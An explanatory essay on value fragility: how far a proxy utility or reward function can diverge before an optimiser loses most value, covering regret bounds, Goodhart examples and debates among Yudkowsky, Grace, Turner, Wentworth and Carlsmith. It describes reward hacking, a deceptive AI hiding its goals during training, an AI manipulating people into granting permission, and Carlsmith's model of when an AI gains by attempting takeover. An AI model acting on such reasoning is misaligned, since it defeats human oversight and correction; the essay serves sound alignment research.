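# How much error in a utility function an optimiser can tolerate

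## The question and what an answer must specify

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that somebody ranks higher. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to represent preferences mathematically. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, meaning its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An optimiser is a process that uses a utility function to make outcomes with high numbers more likely. Human planners and AI systems under training are both examples.

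An optimiser may maximise a function, the proxy, that differs from the true utility function, which ranks outcomes as people intend. Regret is the true utility of the best attainable outcome minus the true utility of the outcome reached. If an optimiser could have reached an outcome worth 10 but reaches one worth 7, its regret is 3. The question is how far the proxy can depart from the true function before regret amounts to most of the attainable value. According to the value fragility claim, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2009, it can hardly depart at all.

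Researchers speak of a reward function instead of a utility function when value builds up step by step, as it does for a vehicle on a journey. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

### Why proxies exist

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, so a designer can pass on only an approximation. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a self-driving car. To write its reward function, somebody would have to measure arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and other factors, and weigh them against each other. Designers therefore tend to pick something measurable that usually goes along with the goal. In one traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the goal is a short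 total commute. Average vehicle speed is a sensible stand-in because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving.

A designer can also learn the proxy from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants, people choose between pairs of outputs, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new outputs, and training pushes the assistant towards high scores. The reward model is still a proxy, learned from a limited set of comparisons.

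When the simulated cars optimise average speed, they block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flows freely and average speed rises, but commutes for the drivers stuck on the ramps grow without limit. This is a case of Goodhart's law: optimising a proxy can lead to outcomes that are bad by the standard the proxy was meant to represent. Higher average speed had meant shorter commutes only in the situations human drivers produce, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

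### The size of an error does not fix its cost

Suppose an optimiser must choose among three options with true utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and picks the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy overrates the second option by 2, that option scores 11 and the optimiser picks it, losing 1 unit of utility. If the proxy overrates the third option by 2, that option scores only 2, so the optimiser still picks the first and loses nothing. If the proxy overrates the third option by 11, the optimiser picks it and loses all 10 units.

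The first two errors are the same size but do different amounts of damage. An error matters only if it changes the optimiser's choice, and the damage then depends on the true utility of the option it chooses. An answer to how much error is tolerable must therefore specify the measure of error, the optimiser, and the level at which an outcome counts as bad.

### The measure of error

Uniform error is the largest gap between the proxy and true utility over all attainable outcomes. Average error is the gap averaged over a stated distribution of outcomes. A proxy can have a very small average error and a very large uniform error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. On a scale from 0 to 1, people give 0.9 to sending both trains straight on,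 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings that divert one train, and 0 to the setting that diverts both, which makes them crash. The agent's utility function matches these values for the first three settings but gives the crash a 1.

With equal weight on the four settings, the average error is 0.25. The uniform error is 1, the largest the scale allows. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so a single mistake of this kind would give an average error below 0.001. The uniform error would still be 1, and a maximiser would still choose the crash.

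Researchers also use other measures. Cross and colleagues count the share of outcomes on which the two functions disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation between proxy and true reward in the situations visited by a reference policy, which is a policy whose behaviour is already known. Marklund and colleagues measure how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. A proxy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a figure for tolerable error means little unless the measure is stated.

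### A common scale

Multiplying every value of a utility function by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the preferences it represents, including preferences between gambles. The raw gap between two functions can therefore come from the choice of units alone. A proxy that rates the three options above at 1,000, 900 and 0 is off by 990 on the first but still leads to the right choice.

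Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the distance between two reward functions can be a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. A reward function can be arbitrarily far from a large multiple of itself that ranks all policies identically, while a tiny reward function can be arbitrarily close to its negative, which reverses the ranking. They therefore standardise the functions before measuring the distance, and express regret as a share of the range in value from the worst policy to the best.

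For sequential tasks, a measure of error should remove potential shaping as well as scale. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts a matching amount on leaving it, which leaves the order of policies the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance that removes this shaping and then compares what remains by correlation, which ignores scale.

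The scale can be fixed in more than one way, and the choice affects how large a loss appears. In the railway example, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, whether or not anyone can reach either. Skalse and colleagues use the attainable range instead. If the only two attainable outcomes are worth 0.90 and 0.89 on the first scale, picking the worse one loses 0.01 on that scale but the entire range on the second.

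### The optimiser

Cross and colleagues define an optimiser by how it changes a starting distribution over outcomes as its power, k, increases. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. Increasing k never lowers the expected value of g, the function that the optimiser maximises, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on outcomes close to g's maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each outcome x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results to sum to one.

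The railway example shows how much the optimiser's power matters. When the four settings are equally likely, expected true utility is 0.50. A Boltzmann optimiser using the faulty function lowers it to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and almost zero at k = 100. The error in the function stays the same, and only the optimisation pressure changes, which is how strongly the optimiser shifts probability towards outcomes that the proxy ranks highly.

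The kind of optimiser matters too. A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, picks at random from the best-rated fraction of options instead of taking the best-rated one. At the junction, a quantiliser that draws from the top half would pick at random between the crash and the best setting, for an expected true utility of 0.45. This is no better than picking at random from all the options, but far better than a certain crash.

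In other cases, optimising a proxy increases true utility at first and then reduces it. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy past the point where true utility begins to fall. Marklund and colleagues argue that capping an agent's capabilities at the right point both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

### The level at which an outcome counts as bad

The strictest standard treats any loss as a failure. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy that ranks the option worth 9 above the option worth 10 fails this test. Almost no proxy passes. If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, the proxy and the true utility function must rank all policies identically, or one of them must give every policy the same value.

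Laidlaw and colleagues say a policy hacks the proxy when it earns less true reward than the reference policy it started from, since the designer might then have done better to keep the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold. If the three-option problem starts from a random pick, worth 6.3 on average, ending up with the 9 is a success by this standard and a failure by the strictest one.

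A third group of results concerns outcomes near the worst. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, expected true utility ends up at or below a chosen number η as power grows without limit. Regret is then at least the best attainable value minus η. In the extreme case, η is the lowest value of any outcome.

Marklund and colleagues place their threshold higher than that. They fix true reward to a scale from −1 to 1 and define catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between the levels two robots would reach. The first runs an untrained neural network as its policy and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward function, so it would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with disastrous results. Marklund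 and colleagues note that an agent could do still worse, for instance by maximising the exact negative of the true reward.

The strict standard is a poor guide to fragility, because a proxy can fail it while losing very little value. Evidence that most of the value is lost has to use one of the lower levels.

With all three items in place, the question has a definite answer: the tolerance threshold, which is the largest error, on a stated measure, at which a stated optimiser still keeps regret below a stated level. For the options worth 10, 9 and 0, some arithmetic gives these limits, with average error taken over the three options equally:

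| Optimiser | Measure of error | Limit if regret must stay below 1 | Limit if regret must stay below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option the proxy rates highest | Uniform | 0.5 | 5 |
| Picks the option the proxy rates highest | Average | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Picks at random | Either | None is small enough | Any error |

The random picker has an expected regret of 3.7 whatever the proxy, so error in the proxy doesn't affect its expected performance, which is very poor.

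### Sensitivity or distance

Much of the informal argument about fragility has left out these details. In 2019 Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, published a post doubting that a small error in a description of human values would mean losing everything of value. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that "distance" between descriptions has no standard meaning, and that two points that look close in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's learned representation. He added that many mathematically simple distance measures do make value look fragile, and that nobody knows which one is relevant.

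Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post and its comments about a year later and thought the discussion had skipped what happens between the error and the result. Turner defines value fragility as how much the desirability of the outcome changes when the motives of the key actors change slightly, given a fixed starting state and fixed dynamics. The dynamics cover everything that turns motives into outcomes. They differ between a full maximiser and a quantiliser with the same flawed function, and between a society that already manages the effects of its machine-learning systems well and one that does not. Two people can agree on the distance and still disagree about fragility because one imagines a sudden takeover by a utility maximiser and the other a gradual spread of AI services under human correction.

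Wentworth replied that he had left out the dynamics on purpose. Researchers can work out once under which distances human values are fragile, then reuse the answer by identifying the relevant distance in each scenario. For an AI that takes over quickly, that distance probably depends on what counts as similar in the AI's own concepts. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close. He conceded that this approach works only to the extent that fragility does not depend on much other context.

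The two then came close to agreement. Wentworth restated Turner's view as a question about two choices an agent could make: X, which maximises the expected value of a utility function u, and X′, which maximises the expected value of a perturbed function u′. The question is whether the expected value of u at X′ is close to its expected value at X. Wentworth preferred to treat utility as a function of world states and to put the dynamics into a constraint on which states the agent can reach. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind and asked for more detail on the constraints. Wentworth then sketched a test based on the curvature of u near its peak.

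Under Turner's framing, a function is fragile or robust only relative to what acts on it. Besides improving the function, people could therefore make the optimiser gentler or society better able to correct it. Wentworth's framing requires a measure of wrongness, without which "a little bit wrong" has no meaning, and it allows a result from one scenario to be applied to another. Neither Turner nor Wentworth settled how close the two expected values must be. Grace's doubts were partly about this, since a future could fall short of the best one and still be recognisably wonderful.

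## Thought experiments about values that are almost right

The best-known argument for value fragility rests on a few imagined futures that Yudkowsky described in a 2009 essay. In each, a very capable mind shares nearly all human values but lacks one.

Yudkowsky describes a mind that lacks boredom, by which he means the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best experience it can produce and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about. It feels as if it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A third mind has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this case is possible.

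He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he doesn't claim this of every dimension. More broadly, he concludes that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards by which people revise them. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures no human could understand. But he thinks one will come about only if something that values it steers towards it, and that the likely alternative is a universe full of paperclips, his stock example of a worthless goal.

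Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of exploring would not lead a superintelligent mind to develop boredom. A mind that maximises expected utility tries new options only while the likely gains justify the effort, and then sticks with the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way. The mind would not see its lack of boredom as a mistake to repair, because nothing is wrong by its own utility function.

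In the comments, Yudkowsky estimated how likely such values were to arise without human influence. He gave a naturally evolved alien species a high probability of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium probability of humanlike boredom and a low probability of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser, he put the probability at medium for pleasure and pain, and low for both boredom and humour. He gave only brief reasons for these estimates.

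Some readers disagree with his verdict on the repeated experience. One wrote that millions of years of a single peak experience, with the capacity for boredom removed, would be a good outcome, though not as good as some others. On that view, the future still has value, but regret is large because something far better was attainable.

### Nine digits out of ten

Yudkowsky later compared an almost correct goal system to an almost correct phone number. Dialling nine of his ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to somebody who is 90% similar to him. Another commenter replied with the example of a phone book, where somebody who loses one number out of ten can still reach the other nine people. This works because each entry in a phone book is useful without the others, unlike the digits of a phone number.

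A flipped sign is a more extreme case. Suppose a programmer writes down the true utility function but types a minus sign in front of it. That one wrong character makes a maximiser seek out the worst outcome it can reach. If true utility runs from −1 to 1, the flipped function scores the best outcome −1 and the worst 1, so the uniform error is 2, the largest the scale allows.

The mind that lacks only the value of boredom is a similar case. Its utility function omits one value from a long list, but it gives endless repetition a top score, while the true function, if Yudkowsky is right, gives it almost nothing. In all these cases, the mistake can be described briefly but the uniform error is very large, so they provide no evidence about a function whose values are close to the true ones everywhere.

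### Adding and multiplying

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends mainly on how the dimensions of value combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0% to 100%. If they contribute independently and equally, total value is the average of the scores. If each is worthless without the others, a simple model of total value is the product of the scores.

| Scores on the ten dimensions | Value as a sum of equal shares | Value as a product |
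|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Nine at 100%, one at zero | 90% | 0% |

If all the scores are equal, keeping half of the value requires 50% on each dimension when the scores are added and about 93% when they are multiplied. With a hundred dimensions, the requirement stays at 50% for the sum but rises above 99% for the product.

It seems plausible that consciousness multiplies the other dimensions of value, since many people think that nothing in a universe without experience would matter to anybody. This is less plausible for humour, because most people would not call a happy and varied but humourless civilisation worthless. Human value may well be a mixture, in which some dimensions multiply the rest and others add to them. Such a mixture fits Yudkowsky's remark that losing a single dimension is fatal only in some cases.

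The argument also requires the neglected dimension to fall to zero, or close to it. Turner suggests it might, because a world that people would find decent takes resources, and most goals are best served by using those resources for something else. A later section covers a theorem on objectives with missing attributes that makes this reasoning precise. Without that competition for resources, a mind might produce variety as a by-product of something it does value, such as discovery.

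### How many errors are like these

One convincing example is enough to refute the claim that small changes in values are always harmless. Readers who agree with Yudkowsky about even one of his imagined futures should therefore accept that some small changes are ruinous.

Examples cannot show how common such changes are. Showing that would require specifying a range of possible errors, saying how likely each one is, and working out how many are ruinous. One commenter made nearly this point in 2009, objecting that the claim about dull futures has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the list of possible utility functions to draw from. Yudkowsky also chose his examples because they are ruinous, so they are not a fair sample of the mistakes a designer or a training process would make.

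The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that neither the examples nor the abstract arguments yet establish when fragility holds, and he gives cases where it fails. The goals "make at least one paperclip" and "maximise paperclips" are close in wording, and a future optimised for the second satisfies the first completely. A future optimised for the first need not maximise paperclips, so fragility can hold in one direction only. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock, because none of these suffer.

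### Grace's objections and the replies

In a 2019 post, Katja Grace questioned whether the errors in these examples are typical. Usually, a person in the example writes out a description of value and omits something entirely. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system's model of a face is also imperfect, but most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. She guesses that learned values would be wrong in this milder way and would destroy far less.

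A simple calculation supports the distinction between underweighting a value and omitting it, even if total value is a product. Suppose an optimiser divides a fixed budget among ten dimensions, and value is the product of the ten amounts. The best plan gives each dimension 10% of the budget. If the optimiser's function gives one dimension half its proper weight (an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1), that dimension receives about 5% of the budget, and the result still has 84% of the attainable value. At a tenth of the proper weight, the result has 26%. If the function omits the dimension, that dimension receives nothing and the value is zero. In this model, moderate errors of emphasis are tolerable even under full maximisation, but omissions are not.

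One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a system that produces typical faces is not searching for the most face-like image possible. One commenter proposed finding the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier and checking whether people recognise a cat in it. The commenter also quoted research on visualising neural networks, in which simple optimisation of this kind gave images full of noise and meaningless patterns. A network can recognise ordinary cats well and still give its highest score to something that is plainly not a cat. Grace's comparison is therefore safest for an optimiser that stays close to ordinary cases.

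Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that machine learning is good at finding which things are similar. He expected that models trained on richer data would have approximately the human concept of a tree. He did not claim to know what data would teach a model human values, and he preferred AI systems that try to help people, much as a personal assistant can help an employer without knowing everything the employer values. Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect the result to carry over to values. He also wanted a way to verify in advance that a model's concepts match human ones. He said an engineer designing the world's largest bridge would run simulations before going ahead, rather than rely on earlier bridges having stayed up. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, so the two were partly answering different questions.

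Another commenter thought that Grace's argument works for a system with roughly the intended goals but fails for a deceptive one, which behaves well in training only to protect different goals. Training no longer moves such a system's goals towards the intended ones, so its goals could be completely wrong.

Grace also objects that people may be able to correct an AI's errors if it gains power gradually. A sudden AI takeover would make the errors permanent. But if AI systems become a large part of the economy while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on how fast people correct errors compared with how fast AI gains influence. Grace points out that the world already has many agents with somewhat wrong goals, such as corporations and political movements, and many forces that restrain them, such as law and social pressure. She had seen little analysis of how these effects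 compare in size, and the balance did not look obviously bad to her.

One commenter replied that these restraints work because no existing agent is powerful enough to escape them. Even the strongest governments have failed to eliminate dissent. An agent stronger than most others combined would face no such limit, even if it reached that position slowly. Another commenter worried that advanced AI may be humanity's last good opportunity to get its values right, so any error left by then would stay. Grace had considered a version of this, in which AI gains power faster than people can correct it. She thought its values might still be good enough by then to produce a wonderful future.

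Steve Byrnes, who also commented on the post, saw a reason for hope even if AI gains power suddenly. His reason was corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that understood and respected the human desire for autonomy and control would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could fix its other mistakes later. Turner thought this comment underrated, because humans would still steer the future through the AI.

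Byrnes's proposal reduces how much has to be right at the start. An AI could be wrong about boredom or beauty as long as it was right about when to ask. But its idea of human control would have to stay accurate under strong optimisation, and an AI that manipulated people into giving permission would satisfy a faulty version of that idea. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is also hard because most goals give an AI an incentive to take control.

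### What an AI would do with the world, and whether it would take it

Discussions of fragility often combine the claim that an AI would make a bad future if it ruled the world with the claim that it would try to rule. Carlsmith separates them. Yudkowsky's thought experiments bear directly on the first claim, because in them a mind already controls the future and the question is what that future is worth to people.

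The second claim depends on the AI's incentives. Carlsmith lists five things that affect them:

- how satisfied the AI would be with the best peaceful alternative;
- how much it values the world after a successful takeover;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way;
- how likely it thinks success is;
- how much it dislikes a failed attempt.

If takeover is extremely easy and the AI can find a method it doesn't object to, fragility hardly matters. An AI that expects to get 99% of what it wants from a human-run future could still take over for the remaining 1%. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning could apply even to a superintelligence with excellent values, unless those values include an objection to taking control.

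Fragility matters more when takeover is risky, because it applies to the AI's values as well as to people's. People would find a future optimised for slightly different values nearly worthless, and an AI with such values might think the same of a future optimised for people. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0, and the AI has no objection to the methods, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success is higher than the value it places on a human-run future. An AI that values that future at 0.99 needs a chance above 99%, while one that values it at 0.01 needs only a chance above 1%.

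Fragile values therefore make conflict both more likely and more harmful. Carlsmith suggests that people could weaken an AI's incentive to take over by credibly promising to share power, so that the AI finds a future without a takeover acceptable. An AI with short-term goals might also have little reason to object to human rule, since a human-run world would not reach its extreme form until long after the period the AI cares about.

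Carlsmith also thinks paperclips are a misleading example, because a goal of making paperclips is very different from human values. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of these concepts. Under mild optimisation, its behaviour might stay close to what people want. He thinks some degree of extreme optimisation is necessary to make its behaviour diverge from that, and he leaves open how much.

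Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for the common expectation that spreading power over many agents reduces the danger. If a hundred AI systems divided the universe and each filled its share with a different kind of office supply, people would be no better off than if one system had filled it all with paperclips. One commenter replied that agents could value each other's autonomy, which would make their values less fragile, though it is unclear whether that respect would survive long reflection.

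### One person's values by another's standard

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) extends the fragility argument to differences between people's values. The theoretical argument is that strong optimisation pushes the world into extreme states, where value systems that agree in everyday situations diverge. Carlsmith takes this to suggest that a future optimised for one agent's values would be worth about as much to another agent as a randomly chosen universe. This reasoning is not specific to machines, so the same should hold between two people unless some further fact about humans prevents it.

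A commenter in an online discussion drew the opposite lesson from imagining that their best friend, whose values differed slightly from their own, became superintelligent. It seemed to the commenter that things would still go pretty well. They asked whether the friend's values were a 90% or a 99.9% match, and whether that was close enough.

Anyone who trusts a friend in this way has to accept that some differences in values are tolerable even when the person who holds them has enormous power. A reader who doesn't share that trust has reason to worry about people with superintelligent tools as well as about AI. Carlsmith describes two ways humans might escape the problem. People who start with different values might converge after enough reflection, which would shrink the differences that matter. People also care to some extent about whether others get what they want, and an optimiser with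 that concern would produce some of what others value. Neither escape is certain, and our trust in friends comes from experience with friends whose power is limited.

### How narrow the target is

Another approach to fragility is to ask how many possible futures come close to the best one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, a value of 1. It values futures in between by comparing them with gambles on those two outcomes, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of either. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", so the corresponding limit on regret is half of the attainable value.

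In one thought experiment, called the common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live happily and freely in the solar system, without war or needless suffering. This society could have a serious flaw that nobody living there notices, even though it sounds close to ideal. For example, if only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to knowledge, friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a society of blissful beings without those other things loses most of the value it could have had if they matter in themselves. Many choices have no option that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

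*No Easy Eutopia* offers multiplication as one explanation of how a single flaw can do so much damage. In one of its examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. The paper also contains a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them scores about 0.48.

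Much of this result comes from multiplying the factors. In the toy model, only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that 0.48. If value were the average of the same five factors, about 69% would reach half of the equivalent top score. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, as they might if good institutions improved everything at once, about 13% of futures would pass even with multiplication. The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured whether the real factors multiply or how closely they move together.

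Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider a linear view, on which twice the resources put to the best use produce twice the value. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, so a society that used every galaxy would still miss most of the possible value unless most of its resources went to something very close to the best use.

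Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on value, as in bounded views, usually does not make a great future easier to reach. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The value curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so in practice the bounded view works like a linear one.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it limits the value of each separately and adds the results, treats the two symmetrically, and counts the common-sense utopia around one star as at least halfway to the ceiling. Then one star system's worth of bad things subtracts at least half of the maximum value. A civilisation spanning all the reachable stars would be left with no more than half of the maximum,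 even if it got the full value of its good things. By *No Easy Eutopia*'s estimate, one part in 10²² devoted to bad things would be enough to cause this loss.

A great future is easy to reach if the ceiling on value applies after bad is subtracted from good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this version of the view implausible. A future with a million galaxies of bad things and a million of equally weighty good things would be no better than extinction, because the two would cancel out, yet adding a single common-sense utopia would make that future mostly great.

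*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the work, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The summary acknowledges a strong intuition in favour of the guarantee but concludes that the intuition is mistaken. Somebody could equally take it as evidence against linear views. The analysis also leaves out moral views on which some futures cannot be compared.

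A very low score can also make a future sound worse than it is. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant who writes as one of the series' authors acknowledges that a future described as one hundred-thousandth as good as the best sounds barren. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score that low, so a future with a tiny score could still be one that its inhabitants have good reason to love.

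A commenter on the summary doubted that the answers matter in practice yet because, whatever the best future turns out to be, the immediate tasks are to align AI and to make sure well-intentioned people direct it. The reply was that the questions do matter, but the work is exploratory and it is not yet clear how much progress people can make on them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill count futures in which nobody makes a serious effort to reach the best one, which is the main limitation of their work for judging tolerable error. They say that people might still hit a narrow target by agreeing on what is best or by compromising. An optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function also aims at a target, and it can do much better than a random choice. In the budget example above, a random split among the ten dimensions would rarely reach half of the attainable value, but the optimiser that gave one dimension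 half its proper weight reached 84%.

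## Guarantees when the error is small everywhere

A limit on uniform error is also a limit on regret, however hard the optimiser works. Let u be the true utility function and p the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than ε on any attainable outcome. Let x be the best outcome by u, and let y be the outcome the optimiser picks because p rates it highest. Then:

- u(y) ≥ p(y) − ε, because p overrates y by at most ε;
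- p(y) ≥ p(x), because the optimiser picked y;
- p(x) ≥ u(x) − ε, because p underrates x by at most ε.

Together, the three lines give u(y) ≥ u(x) − 2ε, so regret is at most 2ε. No smaller bound holds in general. If ε is 1 and two options are worth 10 and 8, the proxy can score both at 9. The optimiser may then pick the worse one and lose 2, which is 2ε. If the optimiser's choice scores δ below the proxy's maximum, regret is at most 2ε + δ.

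This bound doesn't depend on the optimisation pressure or the number of outcomes. Value is also not fragile by this measure of error, because the loss grows in proportion to the error and value never suddenly collapses. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1), a maximiser whose function has a uniform error below 0.25 reaches a mostly great future, worth more than 0.5.

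### Approximation and generalisation

In a comment on an essay by Carlsmith about value fragility, Wentworth used this proof to argue that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. A proxy that is roughly right everywhere does little harm, so one that does great harm must be badly wrong somewhere. In real cases, he argued, an approximation works well within some region but is not even roughly right well outside it. The traffic simulator, with its blocked on-ramps, fits this description.

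Wentworth thought that much of Carlsmith's essay still held despite this point, but that one issue became crucial. An AI that wants to give people what they value has to rely on its own idea of what they value, and in extreme circumstances that idea may be very different from theirs. In the hardest version of the problem, he thought, there may be no clearly correct account of what someone's values imply so far from ordinary life. If so, neither the true utility function nor the error has a definite value there.

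The proof uses the proxy's accuracy at only two outcomes, the best one and the one the optimiser picks. But the proxy's errors affect which outcome the optimiser picks, so a designer who wants a guarantee in advance needs the proxy to be accurate at every outcome the optimiser can reach. Checking a sample of outcomes cannot establish this, because the sample may miss an outcome with a large error.

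### A margin around bad options

A small loss is often acceptable as long as the optimiser avoids disaster. If the true value of every bad option is more than 2ε below that of the best option, the optimiser picks none of the bad ones. A bad option scores at most ε above its true value, and the best option scores at least its true value minus ε, so the best option always scores higher.

At the railway junction, the best setting is worth 0.9 and the crash is worth 0. An optimiser using any function with a uniform error below 0.45 therefore avoids the crash. The same limit would hold at a junction with ten switches and 1,024 settings if the best setting were still worth 0.9 and the bad ones 0. The faulty function in that example overrates the crash by 1, well above the limit.

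### Errors in reward at each step

In tasks with many steps, small errors can add up. Researchers usually apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. An agent that earns 1 at every step then has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

If the proxy reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, then by the same sum its total for any policy is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues prove both this bound and the 2ε rule for totals, which together give a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. A longer horizon raises the largest possible loss and the largest possible total by the same factor, so the loss is still at most 2% of that total.

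The figure of 100 assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that some policy can earn 1 at every step. In a task where the worst policy earns 97 and the best earns 99, a loss of 2 is the entire difference between them.

### Errors in long-run values

Many reinforcement learning systems choose actions using estimates of long-run value. The long-run value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state if it acts optimally. A greedy agent looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state.

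Suppose the estimates are within ε of the true long-run values in every state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the greedy agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). They consider the state where the agent's loss, L, is largest. The agent may choose the wrong action there because the estimates are up to ε too high for one next state and up to ε too low for the other. The values of next states are discounted by γ, so this choice loses at most 2γε. From the next state onwards, the agent loses at most L, also discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

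With γ = 0.99 and values up to 100, an error of 1 gives a bound of 198 on the loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports this as a 198% error in policy value and calls the bound pessimistic but finite. However, an agent can lose at most 100, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible loss.

A simple example shows that such an agent can lose everything. At each step, the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or start a job that gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step. Starting at once is worth 100, and so is the waiting state, because an agent there can start straight away. Now suppose the agent knows the rewards exactly, but its value estimates are wrong by about half of one percent, at 100.51 for the waiting state and 99.49 for the job. Waiting one more step appears to be worth 0.99 × 100.51, or about 99.505, while starting appears to be worth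 1 + 0.99 × 99.49, or about 99.495. The agent therefore waits, and because it faces the same comparison at every step, it waits forever and gets no reward.

The guarantees therefore tolerate much less error in long-run values than in rewards. To keep the loss below 2 out of 100 at this discount factor, they require reward errors below 1% of the reward scale and value errors below about 0.01% of the value scale. An error in long-run value can mislead the agent again at every step, while an error in reward counts once for each step.

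Singh and Yee also show that if the rewards are wrong by at most α as well, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ), which reduces to the formula for reward errors when the value estimates are exact. Calculating ε directly requires the true long-run values. Without them, an algorithm can still calculate δ, the largest change that one more round of one-step planning would make to its estimates, and ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this limit for ε multiplies the ε term by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

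An agent can also fail completely at its task while losing little discounted reward, as Singh and Yee point out. Suppose an agent's only task is to reach a goal 50 steps away for a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Reaching the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never gets there has a regret of only that amount. In such a task, the designer has to consider the discount factor when deciding how much regret is acceptable.

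*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to agents that judge uncertain outcomes by a general measure of risk instead of by their average.

### Overestimates and underestimates

The uniform bound treats overrating and underrating alike, although they do different amounts of harm. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove an upper bound on regret that separates them. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any option. For the second, each option's shortfall from the best option is added to the amount by which the proxy underrates it, and the term is the smallest of these sums. In some cases regret equals the bound.

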